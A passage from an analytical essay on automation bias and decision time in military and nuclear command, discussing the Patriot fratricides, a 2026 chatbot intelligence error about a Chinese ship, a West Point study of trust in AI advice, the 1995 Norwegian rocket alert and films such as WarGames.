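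It also pointed out how few real targets there were. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would have been false. The actual error rate is not known, but a crew that believed its system was 99.99% accurate would have had far too much confidence in any particular alarm. Most Patriot crews had no experience with this problem, which NORAD's officers had dealt with for years.

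But the Patriots also seem to have stopped all nine ballistic missiles they engaged. The designers had expected heavy attacks, in which a crew that paused over every track would let some missiles through. The same trust that led to the deaths of Main and Williams probably saved other people. More human control is therefore a less obvious remedy than it sounds. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, also argued that crews with little experience cannot usefully supervise a complicated machine, however much formal control they have, because they don't know when its output looks wrong.

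Whether the crews were biased at all is also debatable. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an individual who trusts a machine too much from an organisation whose procedures tell people to do so. By that standard, much of the fault in the Tornado case lies with the people who wrote the training and the classification rules, and a psychological test of the crew might have found nothing unusual.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

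In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, and a chatbot had produced it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Their account, as summarised by Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, runs as follows:

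1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asks an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combines public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identifies the cargo.
3. The analyst uses AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and the report circulates within the military.
4. The military prepares to intercept the ship. Aircraft take off, and armed personnel get ready to board.
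5. Officials look more closely at the underlying intelligence, discover the chatbot's mistake and stop the operation.

CNN had four anonymous sources. According to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described plans to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were in the air. The discovery came "only just before the planned operation", according to the same extracts. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions, and US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story is credible because four sources agree on the outline, but the details could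 still change.

The analyst seems to have made a textbook error of commission, but nobody outside the military knows what he or she checked, how much time there was, or whether the command had approved the chatbot for this work. Those facts would help show whether the analyst was careless or was working normally under a bad procedure.

The commanders made a different mistake from the Patriot crews, who knew that a computer had classified the object on their screen. CNN's account suggests that officials learned of the AI's involvement only when they examined the report. If so, the commanders were trusting a familiar kind of document from a colleague rather than a machine. An intelligence report in the standard format normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence, but the AI reproduced the format without doing so.

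Keeping people in charge therefore does not prevent this kind of error. People made every decision in the case, from sending the report to launching the aircraft. Every step would have complied with a human-in-the-loop rule like the one for nuclear launches, on which Shanahan sees a growing international consensus.

One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war". That is possible, but it's one person's judgement, and a boarding is several steps short of a war. In a fairly close precedent from 1993, American officials said that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection, but the immediate risk was a clash with China, not a nuclear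 launch. Such a clash matters here mainly because it would make both nuclear powers more willing to believe the next warning they received. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could be wrong about a Chinese cargo without using a chatbot.

With AI, such a claim can appear faster, and fewer people may have looked at it. The chatbot drew on both public and secret sources, so its answer may have looked as if several kinds of evidence agreed, when it was one program's interpretation of them. An officer who wanted to check the answer would have had to go back to the original intercepts and the manifest. Somebody eventually did, and that stopped the operation.

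The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target selection. Schuler says different organisations use different systems and safety procedures. If that is right, the command a report comes from may determine whether anyone rereads the raw intelligence before an operation.

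### Are soldiers more prone to it?

Soldiers are probably especially vulnerable because they work under time pressure, may know little about how the software fails, and have commanders who want results faster. Kahn and colleagues cite a study in which an Army unit using Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than 2,000. Twenty people cannot check as much as 2,000 did. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, by Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, raises the concern that language models have led companies to advertise systems that act on battlefield data as well as analysing it.

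Until recently, though, researchers had tested mostly civilians. For a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little were the most inclined to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot were better at judging when to rely on it. Very few people were in the last group, and only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI.

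For the 2026 study, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each participant had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds for each round.

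In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either "an AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could then change it. The researchers varied whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. They looked for automation bias only in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the correct answer in the picture.

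| | General public | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of those rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as an estimated share of rounds in which the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. The two rows of figures on this differ because the AI was wrong in only about half of the rounds. The gap remains in the fourth row, where the estimates also allow for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI. The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. Members of the public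 of the same age hardly responded to how well tested the adviser was.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, as the last row seems to show, but the figures probably don't support this. They say the count covers only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals look too large for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and the adviser was an AI in four of the nine experimental conditions, which makes about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The count for the cadets is 516, so it must include nearly all of them. A cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept that answer would then count as having rejected the advice. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but it may also include cases where the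 participant and the AI agreed.

The same quirk strengthens the main result in one respect. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only someone who was right to begin with. The public did worse than the cadets in the practice rounds, so they probably started with fewer correct answers that wrong advice could change. If they were right at first as often as in those rounds, wrong advice changed roughly 35% of their correct answers, compared with 10% of the cadets'.

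But a score of 52% on a question with two answers is barely better than guessing. By the formula above, people who can't tell the aircraft apart should listen to an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. Some of what the study counts as bias in the public may be reasonable trust in a description that the researchers made up. Adjusting for the practice scores doesn't settle this, because five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The cadets may have resisted bad advice mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft. That would still be useful to know, because an army can teach skill at the underlying task, which Hawley thought the Patriot crews lacked.

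Other limits make it hard to apply the result to a command post. The cadets were volunteers from one course, who earned a little extra credit and had nothing at stake. The public had taken the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used chatbots. The experiment could not detect errors of omission. Participants could also always check the AI by comparing a picture with a guide, but the officers who received the report about the Chinese ship had no such picture.

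Even so, the study is a reason to be less alarmed than usual. It is direct evidence against the prediction that people in military training will accept whatever a screen shows them. It also fits the record of NORAD's officers, who soon doubted their displays in 1979 and 1980. It does not conflict with the ship incident, because a low error rate can still produce many errors. Suppose analysts ask chatbots 100,000 questions in a year and 1% of the answers are seriously wrong. If analysts accept 8% of those, about the cadets' rate, 80 wrong answers get through, compared with about 180 at the public's rate.

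That suggests putting effort into the second check as well as the first. Kahn and colleagues cite a recent review that concludes the best designs make users engage critically with the machine's answer and verify it independently. It warns that explanations can backfire if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. In the ship case, a plain note that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have prompted a commander to check the manifest before the aircraft took off.

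### The villain and the doubter

Films about nuclear war often include characters who doubt machines, and the doubters are usually right. In *WarGames*, the computer's designer hurries to the warning centre to tell the general that the missiles on his screens are not real. In *Colossus* and *The Terminator*, the mistake was to trust the machine at all. Popular accounts of Stanislav Petrov follow the same pattern, with one sceptical man preventing a faulty computer from causing a nuclear war.

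*WarGames* might be a useful education against automation bias, which is a failure to doubt the machine. An officer who grew up on the film at least knows that a convincing display can be false. A little of that suspicion could have saved the two people killed in the Tornado case.

The survey of the cadets gives a reason to question the idea that fear of malevolent machines makes people check them more carefully. Researchers asked the cadets and the public about their attitudes to AI, and scored each statement by subtracting the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. On whether AI is "sinister", the public scored +7 and the cadets −33. But the cadets worried more about AI's dangers (+36 against +16) and were much less willing to believe that it is more accurate than people (−7 against +27). The cadets, who were better at resisting bad advice, saw AI as a tool that makes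 mistakes rather than as a villain. However, this compares only two groups, and individual participants' beliefs about AI did not predict their errors.

Looking for a villain can also distract people from the cause of a disaster. In late February 2026, an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that critics quickly blamed AI for the more than 150 deaths, but that former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign said humans were at fault. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note that the building was a school, and that some military systems did not share information. If officers assumed that anything important would appear in the targeting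 system, this was partly an error of omission, but the published accounts do not establish that they did.

The films also make doubting computers look wiser than it is. The crew of the *Vincennes* were wrong to trust themselves over the computer, and a viewer who had learned only to distrust machines would have made the same mistake. The general in *WarGames* is right to hold back because someone with good evidence tells him the attack is a simulation, but his doubt would have been no use if the missiles had been real.

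*Fail-Safe* comes closest to ordinary automation bias, though critics in the 1960s hardly noticed. The crews fly on to Moscow because they trust a signal from a machine. The president cannot talk them out of it by radio because they have been trained to treat any voice at that stage as a possible enemy trick. In the film version, the lead pilot's wife pleads with him and he refuses to believe her. The crews are neither stupid nor malicious. Like the Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, they follow careful instructions about what to trust, but the people who wrote those instructions had imagined a different emergency.

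Most of these films, even *Fail-Safe*, reveal the fault to the audience before the pilots know about it. Viewers therefore don't experience automation bias themselves. They watch the characters believe a false display and wonder how anyone could. A more accurate film would show the audience a dull, well-formatted report about a ship's cargo, let them believe it along with the characters, and wait until the aircraft were in the air to reveal that nobody had read the manifest.

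## Too little time to decide

Officials had time to reread the intelligence about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it, but a president who hears that missiles are on their way may not. According to NTI's *New Interactive*, the retired general Michael Hayden said the American launch system is "designed for speed and decisiveness", not for debating the decision.

### How many minutes are left

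Decision time is the minutes leaders have between a credible warning and the deadline for ordering a response. If they want to launch on warning, that deadline comes well before the enemy warheads land, because their own missiles need time to get away.

Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, starts from a flight time of about 30 minutes for a Russian land-based missile. The campaign group Back from the Brink gives 25 to 30 minutes, and 10 to 15 or less for a missile fired from a submarine offshore. Four things use up that time:

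- Detection and the first alert take about 4 minutes. This is the upper figure reported for China's satellites, and American ones are probably no slower.
- Assessment takes 8 minutes, if the staff work as fast as NORAD did in November 1979, when it gave its formal verdict eight minutes after the false data appeared.
- Briefing the president takes perhaps 2 minutes. This figure is a guess.
- Sending the order and getting the missiles clear takes 7 minutes. The National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1975 RAND report that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision.

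These add up to 21 minutes. In June 1980 officers recognised the error in only about three minutes, so the last column of the table uses a shorter assessment time.

| Flight time | Kind of missile | Minutes left, 8-minute assessment | Minutes left, 3-minute assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Land-based, slower estimate | 9 | 14 |
| 25 | Land-based, faster estimate | 4 | 9 |
| 15 | Submarine, slower estimate | −6 | −1 |
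| 10 | Submarine, faster estimate | −11 | −6 |

The first result is close to the estimate that Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, gave The Japan Times (2017), which was that a president would have at most 10 minutes. Lewis's estimate is "at best 2-3 minutes". The first result would fall to Lewis's figure if the other steps took six or seven minutes longer, which is easy to imagine if the president is asleep.

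Each minute cut from the warheads' flight leaves the president one minute less to decide, because the other steps take as long as before. If the flight takes 25 minutes instead of 30, the president loses five minutes, which is more than half of the time to decide. A negative decision time means that the warheads land before the defender's missiles can escape, unless people skip steps.

The sum simplifies a real crisis. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) point out that leaders would go back and forth between assessing the attack and considering responses. A submarine-launched missile would also take less time to reach Washington than to reach the silos far inland, so the president might worry more about being killed than about losing missiles. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack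 on the leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. They add that even perfect sensors would gain only seconds or minutes, because the missile's flight time sets the limit.

### The Norwegian rocket

Russia faced the submarine version of this problem on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the Northern Lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, in a letter that the research institute Chatham House dates to 21 December and the Los Angeles Times (1995) to 14 December. The news apparently never reached the radar crews.

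Forden and colleagues reconstructed what the radar detected. The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, dropped its first two stages before it rose above the radar's horizon. The burnt-out third stage then coasted into view behind the fourth, much as the discarded first stage of a Trident, the American submarine missile, trails the rest. The rocket also shed its nosecone at about the same height and speed as a Trident does.

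The rocket was flying away from Russia, but its path crossed the route that missiles from the main Minuteman fields would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion high above that route could have blinded Russian radars to a larger attack. Russia's satellites showed that nothing had risen from the American missile fields, but Russia could not use them to rule out more Tridents, which could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radar first detected them. Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. If Tridents had been following it from the Atlantic, that could have used up all of the leaders' warning time.

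President Boris Yeltsin said soon afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and had followed the rocket "from beginning to end" with his defence minister and generals. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) sets this beside later accounts, which disagree widely:

- Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".
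- Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alarm went automatically all the way up to Yeltsin's briefcase, but that the alert ended within minutes and reportedly never reached the missile crews.
- Pavel Podvig thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin on the day. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for him the next day, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

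*Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (Wright, 2015) goes further than Sokov and says the launch led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack. Yeltsin's statement is weak evidence for this, because he had a reason to exaggerate. The newspaper Kommersant observed that the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's military reputation, and that the rocket gave him a chance to remind the world of his nuclear briefcase. Podvig's evidence is also limited, because it consists of his knowledge of the system and conversations with people who worked in it.

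Still, the sceptics have the better case, because even an open briefcase would not have put Yeltsin one step from a launch. Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that leaders might not have retaliated even after a single explosion, assuming it was an accident.

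Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favor of this procedure, partly because their leaders could not count on having even a few minutes' warning. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its borders. The planners also expected enough of their forces to survive an attack to retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

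The country with less warning time was therefore better protected against a false alarm. That may be changing, because Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as possible grounds for nuclear use since 2020. But Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep enemies uncertain, and he suspects that the basic procedure hasn't changed.

### Forces that can wait

Schelling had explained the principle in 1960, in the article that praised *Red Alert*. A country can preserve its ability to retaliate by detecting an attack early enough to fire before its weapons are hit, or by building weapons that survive the attack. Warning and survivability are therefore partial substitutes. They also compete for money, which can go to better sensors or to submarines and stronger silos.

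When an alarm sounds, leaders can wait only if their forces would survive an attack. Schelling thought such forces gave "double security", because they also calm the adversary. If a false alarm in Washington sends bombers into the air, Moscow can wait as long as it knows that Washington can wait too.

The United States already has much of this security. According to Kimball, about 950 warheads are at sea on four or five submarines at any time, and the country has 400 land-based missiles. Each of these missiles now carries one warhead. If an attack destroyed every silo, about 70% of these warheads would remain, and they could destroy any attacker.

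To retaliate, a country needs a surviving president or successor as well as surviving warheads, and the order has to reach the submarines. Chambers and colleagues warn that a president who expected to lose contact with the forces might feel pressure to fire early, even if the submarines were safe. Protecting the communications network may therefore give a president more time to decide than protecting more missiles would.

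### The dispute over launch on warning

Critics ask why anyone should plan to fire the silo missiles in response to a warning if the submarines can wait. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel argued in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (1997) that no longer keeping missiles constantly ready to fire would greatly reduce the chance of a mistaken launch. Kimball adds that a retaliatory strike would mostly hit empty silos and people living near military targets, so launching quickly would gain little.

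Some critics of launch on warning have worked inside the defence establishment. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a Russian defence ministry research institute, said he saw no danger at all in the 1995 Norwegian alert. Yet in *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), he urged the Russian and American presidents to abandon launch on warning together and to stop rehearsing it. Someone can consider the 1995 alert harmless and still want leaders never to depend on ten minutes of radar data.

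Chambers and colleagues argue for keeping the option. An enemy planning to destroy the silos cannot be sure that the missiles will still be in them, and must consider that a president with only minutes to think might launch hundreds of weapons. Both uncertainties make a first strike less attractive. Chambers and colleagues also note that officers have recognized every past false missile warning as false before the president had to decide, and that waiting can also be a mistake if more attacks are coming.

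They object particularly to "de-alerting", which means physically changing the weapons so that nobody can fire them quickly. In a crisis, each side might rush to make its missiles ready again, and one might attack before the other had finished. Schelling had noticed the reverse problem, that after a crisis neither side would want to stand down first.

These are good arguments against physical de-alerting, but weaker ones against a policy of waiting. The missiles would stay ready, so there would be no race to prepare them. An enemy could not be certain that a president would keep to the policy, so it would still have to worry that the silos would be empty by the time its warheads arrived. The silos would also still force an attacker to aim at hundreds of targets. The United States would lose some of the enemy's fear of a fast reply.

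Chambers and colleagues consider a massive attack on the silos extremely unlikely and say that American policy does not rely on launch on warning. If they are right, giving up the plan would weaken deterrence only slightly. It would probably not prevent many wars either, because a mistaken launch of this kind is also unlikely. The case for waiting is that firing at an imaginary attack would be a much worse mistake than waiting during a real one. The submarines would remain if the silo missiles were lost, but nobody can recall missiles after they are fired.

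### Minutes that AI could return, and take away

AI could mainly shorten the assessment and briefing, which take ten of the 21 minutes in the sum. If it halved those ten minutes, a president facing a 30-minute attack would have 14 minutes to think instead of nine.

Klare describes the hope that software could sort through the sensor data, separate false warnings from real ones and offer commanders a list of responses. Chambers and colleagues also favour a visual display for the president, who might otherwise have to picture an attack from voices on a conference call. They compare the display to the storm models that help presidents respond to hurricanes.

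The time an AI system saves is useful only if people can trust its answer. As Podvig noted in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that it is right. If the system saves officers five minutes and they spend five minutes checking its answer, the president has no more time to decide than before. Skipping the check would give the president more time, but the information may be false.

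An adversary's faster missiles can also cancel out the time AI saves. Klare describes new missiles that can reach their targets in as little as five minutes. They are meant for targets such as radars and command posts, and may be able to carry nuclear warheads. Even if AI did all the assessment and briefing instantly, the remaining steps in the sum would take 11 minutes.

Automation on both sides could speed up the crisis. Klare compares the danger to a "flash crash", in which trading programs react to one another and share prices collapse. In a "flash war", one country's software would misidentify the other's precautions as preparations to attack and prompt precautions in response, which the other country's software would then misidentify too. Nobody can pause a nuclear crisis for both sides the way a stock exchange can suspend trading. No flash war has happened with nuclear forces, and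 people could slow one down by insisting on approving each step, but their governments would lose some of the speed they bought the software for.

AI might help more before any missile is in the air. During the Cold War, American analysts knew the routine of Soviet nuclear forces well enough to notice changes. Chambers and colleagues say this ability has declined, and recommend rebuilding it so that advisers can start work before an attack. Software is well suited to spotting unusual patterns, and a false hint at this stage would lead officials to meet rather than launch missiles. A false hint could still do harm, because officials who already expected an attack would more readily believe a false missile warning later.

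### *A House of Dynamite*

*A House of Dynamite* is about how little time there is to decide in the 18 minutes or so before a single missile reaches Chicago. Dan Karbler, a former chief of staff at Strategic Command, advised the production.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the film realistic, citing the president's sole authority, the poor information and the advisers missing from the crucial video call. Back from the Brink also praises the film for showing a disaster approaching while everyone follows procedure. Both organisations campaign to reduce nuclear dangers and have reason to welcome the film, but these details match the record of real conferences.

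They also defend the film's depiction of interceptors failing, which the Pentagon disputed. In the film, officials give the success rate as 61%. Kimball counts 12 hits in 21 tests since 1999, or 57%, under highly scripted conditions. But the film's crews fire two interceptors. If each had a 57% chance of hitting and their failures were independent, both would miss only about 18% of the time. A shared design fault or a target with decoys would make a double miss more likely. The failure in the film is believable, though the test record doesn't make it the expected result.

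Kimball calls the lone missile unlikely but plausible, perhaps the result of a test gone wrong or a cyberattack that hid where the missile came from. He says most analysts think an attack would more likely grow out of a regional war and involve dozens or hundreds of missiles.

The pressure to respond before impact is the film's weakest point. Its eighteen minutes fits the earlier sum if the count starts with the first alert, since assessment, briefing and launch would take 17 minutes. But that timing matters only if the silo missiles must be launched before they are hit, and one missile heading for Chicago does not threaten them. Even if an enemy aimed at a few silos, Chambers and colleagues would expect little pressure to fire at once. Kimball thinks the president should take time to find out who launched the missile and talk to other governments.

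The film's general urges haste because the missile may be the start of a larger attack. Russian officers had to consider the same possibility in 1995, when one rocket looked as if it might be clearing the way for others. They kept watching, and no others came. The general's fear is therefore realistic, but he is asking the president to retaliate against missiles that no sensor has detected.

In *WarGames* and *The Final Reckoning*, the characters must stop a machine before it fires, so waiting would be fatal. In *A House of Dynamite*, the missile will land whatever the president decides, and the deadline for retaliating comes from plans that people made, so he could let the deadline pass. The film obscures this by presenting his choice as surrender or suicide, even though a president with submarines at sea could wait for the explosion, find out who was responsible and still retaliate the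 next day.

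## What officials took from the stories

A story can prepare officials for a danger only if it reaches them, changes what they do, and directs their efforts at a real risk. Many claims about the influence of films establish only that the films reached officials. A president who mentions a film in a meeting has evidently seen it, but he may still do what he would have done anyway.

### *WarGames* and the president

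In the best-documented case, *WarGames*, officials first influenced the film. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* collects the memories of people involved. Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the script with Walter Parkes, lived near RAND and spent time in its library, where he met the computer scientist Willis Ware. The military said outsiders could not reach NORAD's computers. Ware told Lasker this was nonsense, because many officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

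Lasker and Parkes also joined a tour of NORAD, and its commander, General James Hartinger, invited them for a drink. Lasker remembers that Hartinger loved the film's message about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, complained that the Defense Department kept pressing him to "speed things up and get humans out of the loop", and mentioned that there had been false alarms. Hartinger became the model for the film's general. He also reported on the November 1979 alarm.

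This is one man's memory of a conversation decades earlier. Lasker dates most of the research to 1979, but Hartinger took command of NORAD only in January 1980, so they probably met later. Still, the visit plausibly explains why the film's false attack looks so much like the real false alarm.

Ronald Reagan saw the film through Lasker, whose parents were friends of the Reagans and regularly had them as guests. Lasker arranged a screening at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after the film opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was there, remembers that Nancy Reagan broke the silence afterwards by asking whether it could really happen. The following Wednesday the president described the plot to cabinet members and congressmen at a White House meeting, and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, much the same question. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, whose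 book *Dark Territory* the magazine quotes, Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan "the problem is much worse than you think".

Vessey's staff had sent the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had once worked at the National Security Agency (NSA). After a series of memos, working groups and studies, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on the security of telecommunications and computers, on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the screening. The directive described the new equipment as "highly susceptible to interception" and unauthorised access, and noted that foreign intelligence agencies were already exploiting it extensively. Latham's draft put the NSA in charge of security standards. Jack Brooks, a congressman from Texas, did not want a spy agency to have that power at home, and Congress later took it away. Kevin Bankston, a technology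 lawyer, says that congressional committees watched clips from the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking.

Reagan saw the film, and there is good evidence that it changed policy, because Kaplan can name the person who acted at each step from Reagan's question to the directive, NSDD-145. But Latham could answer quickly because he already knew about the problem, and NSDD-145 replaced a directive on protecting telecommunications that President Carter signed in 1977. The film probably made the government act sooner and more broadly on a subject that some officials already understood.

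NSDD-145 dealt mainly with a real danger, spies and criminals getting into government systems. It had little to do with the danger in *WarGames*, a false attack on a warning screen. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the film-makers, says that both superpowers took systems offline and put more humans in the loop because of the film. He gives no evidence, and GAO's finding that the Pentagon paid little attention to the cybersecurity of its weapons until about 2014 counts against his claim.

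Bankston points out that Ware had warned the Defense Department about intruders for years, but it ignored him until the warning reached it through Reagan. David Kirby, who studies scientists working as film advisers, calls this "the WarGames effect". He found that many of these advisers take the work hoping to frighten the public into supporting a cause. Here the method worked well because the adviser was right. A president asking the same question about a film with a worse adviser might have sent his staff after a danger that did not exist.

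### The hotline and other claims

Stories about accidental war also came before the hotline, a direct link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. *Red Alert* came out in 1958, and *Fail-Safe*, in which the two leaders talk by telephone while the bombers fly, in October 1962. Thomas Schelling, an early supporter of such a link, credited *Red Alert* with making governments more aware of the need for one.

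That testimony is credible, but it does not show that the novel caused the agreement. Others had proposed a direct link between the governments for different reasons, including Gerard Smith at the State Department and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor who repeatedly pressed the presidential candidates about it in 1960. Objections in both capitals held it up until the Cuban missile crisis, when the American government needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's most important messages. That delay is enough to explain the hotline without the novel. The danger was real, since leaders who could not ask each other about an unexplained event might have to guess. To reduce the risk of misunderstanding, the governments chose written messages instead of telephone calls like those in *Fail-Safe*.

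A similar claim concerns *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, which 100 million people watched. Reagan wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". Common Dreams' *Picturing Armageddon* repeats an argument that the film led him to soften his language and to discuss abolishing nuclear weapons with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1986. Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's policy, and says Reagan had formed his views on nuclear weapons well before he saw the films. The diary partly supports Weinberg, because Reagan went on to write that the country needed a deterrent and had to see that there was never a nuclear war, views he already held. The film is about what bombs do to a town, so it could not have taught him much about how a war might start by mistake.

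More often, officials answer a film by disputing it. In *On the Beach*, fallout kills everyone. The United States Information Agency assured people in 1959 that even if the Southern Hemisphere needed protection from such fallout, "an ordinary basement would suffice". The Air Force made the film *SAC Command Post* a few years later. In October 2025, a week before *A House of Dynamite* began streaming, the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency circulated a memo objecting to the film's depiction of interceptors failing. According to Common Dreams, the agency claimed a 100% success rate and called the plot fictional.

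The agency's figure and Kimball's 57% for all tests since 1999 can both be correct, because the agency's perfect record seems to cover only the four intercept tests since 2014. If each interceptor had a 57% chance of hitting, four hits in a row would happen about 11% of the time. The four hits are some evidence that the interceptors have improved, but they do very little to show that the interceptors never miss.

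The agency evidently took the film seriously enough to prepare a reply, but its reported objections were about the equipment, as *Time*'s objections to *Fail-Safe* had been, and not about how a president should decide with a few minutes left. The agency had an obvious reason to rebut a story in which its own weapon fails, while Reagan had no such stake in NORAD's computers and asked his question before anyone could draft a rebuttal.

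### Films as a way of talking

Officials also use films to explain military AI. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes references to popular culture as "rhetorical repertoires", ready-made images that defence officials use to explain what the technology is for and what might go wrong with it. In 2016, for example, General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" when discussing weapons that might choose their own targets.

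This is good evidence that the stories have reached officials, but not that they have changed anything. Shanahan mentioned *The Terminator* as an example of hype, while Lowther and McGiffin cited it in arguing for an American dead hand, so people can cite the same film and reach opposite conclusions. The Bulletin worries that such talk hides duller uses of AI in data processing, analysis and decision support. If so, the films could do harm by making almost any real system look safe by comparison. An official can truthfully promise that nobody is building Skynet without explaining anything about the software that sorts the warning data.

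Researchers have used survey experiments to look for an effect on the public. In a study of "killer robots" published in 2018, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. But people choose what they watch, and those who already dislike such weapons may enjoy such films. Reminding participants of the films did not shift opinion among them generally, and Young and Carpenter answered the question in their title, whether science fiction affects political fact, with "Yes and No". The study is even weaker evidence of an effect on officials, who know more than the public about the systems and whose careers depend on them.

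### Repairs that needed no film

The repairs to NORAD's computers after June 1980 show that officials can fix a warning system without a story to prompt them. Congressional and GAO inquiries examined the false warnings, and by 1981, two years before *WarGames* opened, NORAD had changed its messages, software and displays. These changes addressed the exact failure path that had produced the alarm, which no film has done.

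Inquiries, however, can begin only after somebody has noticed a failure, and a failure that led to nuclear war would leave few people to investigate it. A story can draw attention to a danger before anything fails. Reagan asked about hackers because the film had made him imagine an attack on a nuclear system, and his question got an answer even though no known attack had prompted it. The record suggests that stories are best at bringing a neglected subject to a leader's attention, and that engineers and auditors then have to work out what the problem is.

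### The rule that a person must decide

Hartinger and the makers of *WarGames* agreed that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and most nuclear-armed states have since endorsed that principle. Fear of Skynet may have helped to make the idea popular, but no document links the policy to a film, and military officers like Hartinger already held the view.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the official statements. It takes its definition from a 2012 Pentagon directive on weapons in general. A human is *in* the loop if the system needs a person to select and authorise each attack, and *on* the loop if the system can act by itself and a person can only step in to stop it.

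| Date | Who | Promise or principle | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Whatever use it makes of AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | National strategy |
| August 2022 | United States, United Kingdom, France | Human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Joint working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
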